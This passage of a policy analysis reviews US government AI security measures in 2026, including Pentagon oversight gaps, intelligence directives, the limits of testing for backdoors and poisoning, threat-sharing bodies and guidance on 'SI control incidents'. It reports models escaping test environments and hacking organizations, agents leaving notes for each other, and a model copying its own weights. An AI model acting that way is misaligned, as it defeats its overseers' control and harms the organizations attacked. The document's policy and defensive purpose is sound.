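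The Pentagon has a reason to care about vendors' restrictions, since a model that refuses a lawful order in combat is in one sense unreliable. But removing those restrictions does nothing to stop poisoning or adversarial inputs. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What to Watch as Pentagon Implements AI, Innovation Reforms* noted that the strategy did not discuss trust between a machine and its operator. An analyst the magazine interviewed wondered whether the military would need a separate effort to test a system's results before relying on them.

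In February 2026 the CDAO still offered the older toolkit, under the department's new name, on two kinds of network for unclassified work. The Marine Corps told the auditor that Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment, where a successful attack could do the most damage.

The auditor also asked 10 parts of the department about one AI project each. Four said none of their project's requirements matched the Responsible AI principles, and three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Continuous monitoring is one of the few specific features the plan says a secure-by-design system should have. The 10 projects are not a representative sample of the 378 the department had reported, but they included automatic target recognition, where an adversarial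 input could make a weapon miss a target or select the wrong one.

Andrew Mapes of the CDAO said in spring 2026 that his office was carrying out both Hegseth's strategy and the Action Plan (Federal News Network, *AI & Data Exchange 2026*, 2026). The auditor's history of Responsible AI lists the strategy as the latest guidance. The department therefore changed its approach after the plan, but public evidence does not show that the change made its AI harder to attack.

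### The intelligence standard

The second recommendation is more specific. It calls for an "IC Standard on AI Assurance" under Intelligence Community Directive 505, which sets the intelligence agencies' rules for AI. A standard normally explains how agencies should carry out a directive's requirements.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025) already covers part of what an assurance standard would need. It requires agencies to keep testing their AI for unexpected changes in performance, track where each model came from, list it in a central registry, and make it auditable. The Biden administration signed the directive on January 17, 2025, three days before leaving office, and the Trump administration kept it with technical amendments.

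The directive also strictly limits the damage from privacy attacks. Each agency must decide whether a model could reveal or recreate classified data it has been exposed to. If it could, the model's output takes the highest classification of any of that data, unless existing guidance justifies a different one. If an agency fine-tuned such a model on Top Secret reports, even its answer to "What is the capital of France?" would be Top Secret by default. This rule makes the model less useful but keeps its answers away from people who could use them to extract secrets.

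The directive lacks a common test. It doesn't specify how to decide whether a model could reveal its training data, how many attacks a tester should try, or what failure rate is acceptable. It orders officials to develop guidelines on the first question, but a good standard could answer all three.

The plan called for ODNI to publish a standard on AI assurance, but none appeared on the office's public list of policies in July 2026, a year later. ODNI may have written one without publishing it. The office does publish some standards, and the list included one under Directive 206, which covers sources in intelligence reports. A notice on the list said that intelligence policies were under review to make sure they complied with the president's orders.

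By then, NSPM-11, issued in June 2026, had rescinded a Biden memorandum, NSM-25, "and associated guidance". Directive 505 requires the agencies' risk rules to include the restrictions and minimum practices in NSM-25 and its companion framework. The privacy advocacy group EPIC objected in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that the new memorandum had no equivalent framework. The old framework banned some uses of AI and required extra scrutiny of others. The intelligence agencies' *AI Ethics* web page still listed that framework in July.

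Federal law still requires the Director of National Intelligence to maintain AI policies for the intelligence agencies, as PolicyRisk's *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies* summarizes. Neither that duty nor the directive's own provisions on testing and tracking depend on the Biden memorandum. But anyone writing the assurance standard in the summer of 2026 had to build on a directive that relied partly on withdrawn rules.

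### The tasks in NSPM-11

NSPM-11 also started work on replacements. The White House gave its budget office and the committee that oversees national security systems 90 days to write a policy on governing AI in those systems. Section 5 added two tasks, due in 120 days (October 3), that overlap heavily with the Action Plan's assurance standard.

Section 5(e) calls for a joint strategy on AI risk and assurance, with guidance setting "baseline AI security practices" for defense and intelligence agencies. The Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of War and the NSA's director lead the work. The plan's recommendation covered only the intelligence agencies, so a common baseline could be more useful to companies that sell to both defense and intelligence agencies.

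Section 5(f) calls for the same three officials to provide standardized methods of testing AI for national security use, at suitable levels of classification. Common tests would let one agency rely on another's results. The methods must also cover "sustainment", which normally means keeping a system in working order after its first deployment. This matters for AI because a developer may update a model every few weeks, and a test of the old version is weak evidence about the new one.

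Under the memorandum, both products go to the White House for review before publication, and the testing methods need to be published only "where appropriate". Agencies could therefore meet the October deadline without publishing anything by then. Some tests should be kept secret for good reason, because a developer or attacker who knew the exact questions could prepare for them.

Testing alone can't rule out a backdoor. If the trigger is a sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 125 trillion possible sequences, and a tester who tried a million a second would need about four years to try them all. The tester would also have to recognize the bad behavior, which is easy if the model produces gibberish but hard if it produces a subtly wrong intelligence assessment. An adequate standard would therefore need to cover where the training data came from and who could change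 it, as well as how the finished model behaves.

NIST has been working on a similar problem for a wider group of users. In August 2025, three weeks after the plan, it proposed adapting its general catalog of security controls to five situations, including the use of generative AI and AI agents, and AI development. The controls for AI development are the most relevant to poisoning, because developers control the training data. Under NSPM-12's default rule, the finished controls could also apply to defense and intelligence agencies.

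### Whether developers will build differently

The government mostly buys its AI from companies that also sell to the public. In August 2026, the Pentagon added Grok and ChatGPT to a portal that already offered Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Guidance for government users can stop an analyst from pasting secrets into the wrong chatbot, but it can't remove a backdoor that the developer trained into the model. Addressing backdoors requires guidance that changes what the developer does.

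Government purchasing requirements could lead AI developers to screen their training data better. Crowell & Moring expected section 5 of NSPM-11 to affect what agencies buy, and the defense act's security framework for Pentagon suppliers has to cover poisoned training data. Better screening would also benefit developers' other customers, because training a separate frontier model just for the Pentagon would usually cost far too much.

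The auditor's evidence is less encouraging. Bot Mutiny reports that the Air Force said its suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. An agency can't check for poisoned data if the developer won't show it the data. Four of the 10 project teams also reported writing no requirements based on the Responsible AI principles, so their contractors had no such requirements to meet.

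Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models shows that a developer may refuse a government customer's terms even when it could lose the business. Developers would probably object less to security requirements, since no company wants to sell a model with a hidden backdoor. Anthropic helped run the poisoning study, so at least one developer was already investigating the problem, though a published experiment doesn't show that a company screens its own data well.

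Directive 505 already orders intelligence officials to set minimum standards for documenting the data used to train AI that the agencies develop, buy or use. If applied to commercial models, these standards would require developers to hand over records that the Air Force says its suppliers don't provide. But the directive exempts free public tools that agencies use unmodified and on the same terms as everyone else. The records could also leave gaps, because a developer that collected billions of web pages may know where each came from but not who edited it.

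## The AI threat-sharing center and the coordinating bodies of 2026

When a developer finds poisoned data or an intruder in its network, other companies could use a warning, because the same attacker may be targeting them too. The Action Plan proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) to pass on such warnings. DHS had not publicly launched one by early December 2026, but the White House had by then created several other bodies that do parts of the same job.

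### How a sharing center works

Industries have run such centers for decades. The financial industry's dates from 1999, before DHS existed, according to Health-ISAC's *ISAC chief on CISA security rollbacks*. A warning typically goes through four steps:

1. A member reports an attack, with details such as the internet address it came from or the text of a fake email.
2. The center's analysts remove anything that identifies the member.
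3. They compare the report with others and send a warning to everyone.
4. The other members block the address and search their old records for it.

The second step matters because companies don't want customers or regulators to learn about a break-in from a rival. It works well for banks, since "a midsize bank in Ohio" could be any of dozens. It would work less well for frontier developers, because if a center with six such members announced that one of them had lost an unreleased model, the other five could probably guess which.

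Sharing centers are also better suited to countering hackers than insiders. Members can safely circulate a hacker's internet address, but not the name of a suspected engineer. They could still share insiders' methods, such as Ding's trick of pasting secret files into a notes app.

### Whom the AI-ISAC was for

Under the plan, DHS would lead the center, working with CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. The center would share information about AI security threats "across U.S. critical infrastructure sectors", according to AGORA's copy of the plan.

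The government recognizes 16 critical infrastructure sectors, and AI is not one of them. Read literally, the plan describes a center that would serve power companies and hospitals, and it leaves open whether a company like Anthropic would be a member, a source of information or neither. Cybersecurity Dive described the AI-ISAC as a center for the AI industry and expected AI companies to use it to exchange information and brief the government. The AI-ISAC would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of a sector.

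In August 2026, the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed settling the developers' status by making AI its own critical infrastructure sector, with CISA in charge of its cybersecurity (Johnson, 2026, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*). The sector would include model weights, data centers and chips. IAPS had made a similar proposal in 2025. Designation brings federal help that is often free, including incident response and threat intelligence, so it would give developers some of the protection that the plan described only vaguely. Matt Hayden, a former DHS official, thought the government would eventually cover at least the frontier models, perhaps within an existing sector such as information technology. He also predicted that agencies would fight over which one would lead.

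Researchers at IAPS welcomed the AI-ISAC. One of them, Joe O'Brien, compared the capability it could provide to a "nervous system" for detecting AI threats. IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's center, disagreed. Its *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argued that AI is one of many tools that attackers use, and that nobody has set up a separate center for phishing. Existing centers already discuss AI threats, and nothing prevents the government from giving them its intelligence today.

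IT-ISAC has an interest in keeping the work, but its argument is sound for attacks that use AI. A bank that receives a convincing fake email needs the same warning whether a person or a model wrote it. The argument is weaker for attacks on AI itself. Most members of the older centers are unfamiliar with poisoned training data and stolen weights, and the people who understand these problems work at a few companies. A dedicated group for AI developers inside IT-ISAC might have solved this faster than a new organization.

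### The center that did not open

The last substantial public news about the AI-ISAC dates from February 3, 2026, when Nick Andersen, then CISA's head of cybersecurity, told reporters that it was a "pre-decisional memo right now", according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). He said there were a couple of options and no timetable. Officials were trying to avoid duplicating what private companies already had, and Andersen wanted a design that wouldn't make the industry feel the need to set up a parallel group later.

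No launch, operator or member list had become public by early December, more than 16 months after the plan came out. This silence is stronger evidence that the AI-ISAC had not launched than it would be for a classified program, because a sharing center has to recruit members, and one that served thousands of hospitals and utilities could not stay secret for long.

A lack of legal protection may be one reason companies would hesitate to join. In July 2026 CISA set up ANCHOR-CI, a new framework for talking to infrastructure companies (Edwards, 2026, *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*). ANCHOR-CI replaced an older council that had protected participants from some legal risks when they discussed attacks in a group. The new charter omits those protections, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal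 Shield Industry Wants*.

A second protection, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, was also in doubt. The act shields companies from certain lawsuits when they share technical information about threats. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) says it was close to expiring in mid-November. If it lapses, company lawyers will have more reason to tell security teams not to share threat information, adding to the antitrust worries that rival AI labs already have.

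### Guidance and known vulnerabilities

Besides the center, the plan called for DHS to issue and maintain guidance for companies on AI-specific threats, and for federal agencies to pass on the AI vulnerabilities they knew about, using existing channels where possible.

Developers had a procedure for reporting attacks on their models to the government before anyone proposed the AI-ISAC. Six months before the plan, CISA (2025) published a playbook for voluntarily sharing information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities, which also explained what the agency would do with the reports it received.

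Since the plan came out, CISA has co-written the September 2026 advisory on distillation and an October guide to AI incidents. Both count as public guidance on AI-specific threats, so DHS has at least partly carried out the first task. There is less evidence of progress on the second task. The closest match is a clearinghouse that the president ordered in June 2026, which mostly handles a different kind of flaw.

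### Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws

Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury Department 30 days, until July 2, to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with AI companies and infrastructure operators, and told it to consult the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. The White House launched the clearinghouse on July 14, twelve days late, under the name Gold Eagle.

The clearinghouse exists because models like Mythos can find software flaws faster than people can fix them. The order, as published in the Federal Register, requires it to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm that they are real, and decide which ones to fix first. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said the clearinghouse included developers of open-source models but did not name them, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026).

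The clearinghouse's most useful job could be setting priorities. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI models find 2,000 flaws in the software a water company uses, and its small staff can install 20 patches a week. Fixing everything would take almost two years. If the clearinghouse can identify the 40 flaws that an outsider could easily exploit, the company can patch those in two weeks. Experts quoted in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government's promises about Gold Eagle were overblown but saw value in this kind of help.

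AI developers benefit too, since they run the same operating systems and network equipment as everyone else, and each patched flaw gives foreign hackers one less way in. But Gold Eagle deals with flaws that AI finds in ordinary software, whereas the plan was concerned with flaws in AI, which need different treatment. A software company can usually patch a faulty program. If hidden text in a document can trick a chatbot into revealing confidential data, the developer may only be able to make the trick work less often, by retraining the model or filtering its input.

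SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that the administration had not specified who would run the program day to day, how it would protect sensitive data, or how it would fit with CISA's existing programs. The missing detail on data protection is worrying because a foreign intelligence service could use a list of confirmed, unfixed flaws to choose what to attack.

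### The October guidance on AI incidents

The guide to AI incidents followed a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organizations. The NSA, CISA and the renamed CAISI (now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence) helped write it. The guide sets out 10 voluntary practices for handling "SI control incidents", which the NSA (2026) defines as cases where AI agents take significant real-world actions outside the user's intent.

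*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) described the agencies' guidance as the government's most detailed on securing AI test environments. The agencies recommend technical barriers around a model under test, monitoring tools from outside the company, and searches for notes that AI agents may have left for each other. They also want senior executives, once informed of the risks, to take part in decisions to pause or restart a project.

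The agencies warn against relying only on other AI systems to monitor a model. But earlier that month, Chris Painter, the president of the evaluation group METR, had told Congress that frontier companies relied almost entirely on AI monitoring. Their reason is that their tests produce far more data than people can read. Human reviewers could still check a random sample and anything involving an outside connection.

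The guide overlaps with protection against spies in one area: its incidents include "data exfiltration", in which an agent moves sensitive data somewhere it shouldn't. A barrier that stops an agent from sending files to an outside server should also hinder an engineer who tries the same thing from inside the test environment. But the NSA's definition covers only what agents do, so it would exclude an employee who walks out with a hard drive or a foreign hacker who breaks in without using the company's agents.

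### The Super Intelligence Force and the missing agency

On October 4, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on his social media site. *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (ABC News, 2026) quotes him as saying it would coordinate the federal effort to keep America ahead in AI. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that it would also coordinate the government's dealings with infrastructure operators, AI companies and civil society groups. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that he was also taking on broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy.

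CISA had no visible part in the announcement. A month later, it was still missing from public discussion of the task force, and *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reported experts' warnings that the group could stumble without CISA. Clayton's office can write a good warning about AI-powered attacks, but a rural water company is more likely to read one from an agency it already knows.

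CISA still has a role in AI security. It helped write the October guidance less than two weeks after the Force's debut, and Executive Order 14409 made it one of three leads for the program on early access to models. Its staff may also be advising the Force privately. But the agency had lost many people, and in February Andersen said it was working with DHS to fill the gaps. The center that the plan wanted DHS to build existed only as a memo when the White House began assigning similar work to others.

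On November 12 the Force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, EconoTimes reported. Collecting such reports and warning others was roughly the AI-ISAC's intended job. The Justice Department, meanwhile, created its own task force to coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI and to serve as the department's main link to the Force, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026).

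### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on September 29, put most of the responsibility on the companies. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Later reports list Musk's company as SpaceX, which owns xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although both run data centers that AI developers depend on.

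Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that the accord asks for:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also make sure their models don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
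3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives the reports.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord creates no legal duties, though it mentions that laws might eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding". According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Amodei stressed that the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks treated the work as done.

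All four layers concern how models behave, and Mascellino's description of them includes nothing about theft, foreign spies or disloyal employees. "Cybersecurity" appears with biological and chemical threats among the risks a model might create, so it refers to a model hacking others, not to attacks on the developer. The accord would cover a model that copied its own weights to an outside server, because that would be unintended access to a technical system, but not an engineer who copied the same file there.

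The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when Clayton's task force met the six companies. The companies agreed to set up the internal teams and hire the outside auditors by December 31, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported that they also set a January date for board reviews. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reported that there are no penalties for missing a deadline.

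The January standards could fill the gap. "Internal controls" could easily include rules on who may copy model weights and who reviews the access logs, and the auditors could check both. The board committee would also help. The former OpenAI employees who complained about security for years did reach the board, but a committee with a duty to see that the company fixes known problems is harder to ignore. The companies could add all this without a new law or another White House meeting.

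The auditors will themselves need monitoring, because they must learn where a developer's controls are weak in order to judge them. A firm that audits three or four labs would know the weaknesses of most frontier AI developers in the US. Four weeks is a short time to choose such a firm and vet its staff, so the companies would be wise to hire by the deadline but withhold the most sensitive details until the vetting is done.

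### Whom a company should call

By December 2026, an AI developer with a security problem had several possible contacts in Washington.

| Channel | Who runs it | What it handles | Does it cover theft or insiders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-ISAC | DHS was to lead; no public launch | AI threats to infrastructure | Unclear |
| CISA's 2025 playbook | CISA | Voluntary reports of AI incidents and flaws | Yes, if they involve a cyber incident |
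| Gold Eagle | Treasury formed it; daily operator not announced at launch | Software flaws | Only flaws that a thief could use |
| NSPM-11 partnerships | Defense, Energy, intelligence director, NSA | Threat intelligence, vetting and other help | Yes |
| FBI | Justice Department | Crimes | Yes |
| Justice Department task force | Justice Department | Enforcement involving AI | Unclear |
| Super Intelligence Force | Jay Clayton | Coordination | Unclear |

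A reasonable argument for having many channels is that no agency has all the relevant skills. The NSA knows how foreign hackers work, the FBI can arrest people, and the Treasury has long experience with banks. Several channels also give a company an alternative when it is in a dispute with one part of the government. Anthropic, for example, could still work with CAISI while suing over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. And if one agency loses half its experts, the others can continue the work.

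The case against having several bodies is clearest in an emergency. A developer might discover that an intruder used a flaw in a supplier's software to read its engineers' messages, and that one of those engineers has just had a surprising job offer from abroad. The developer would have reason to tell the FBI about the crime, the NSA about the technique, Gold Eagle about the software flaw, and CISA so that it could warn other companies. It would be making these four calls while its security team was still trying to find out what the intruder took. A large lab with former intelligence officers on its staff can manage this, but a startup with two security engineers may not call anyone.

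The agencies also have to share information with each other. Seven bodies form 21 pairs, and a report can fail to pass between any of them. A company that has told one agency may assume the rest of the government knows. If three companies report the same attacker to three different agencies, each agency could treat it as an isolated case.

Having many experts is useful, but a company should be able to report once, to a single office that must pass the report to the right agencies within a few hours. OpenAI's 2025 "front door" proposal was similar, though it was mainly for information about models.

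The FBI is the obvious agency to call first about a suspected insider, as it was for OpenAI. It is less clear whom to call about hacking or suspicions that fall short of a crime. CISA looks like the best first contact for those, because it has a published procedure, doesn't prosecute anyone, and has less interest of its own in a developer's models than the NSA does. But it would need more staff, and the White House would have to bring it back into the discussion.

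Any choice would probably start the turf war that Hayden predicted, and the Force is the only body with a mandate to settle it. Clayton could begin by publishing a one-page list of whom to call about what, which would require no legislation and almost no money.
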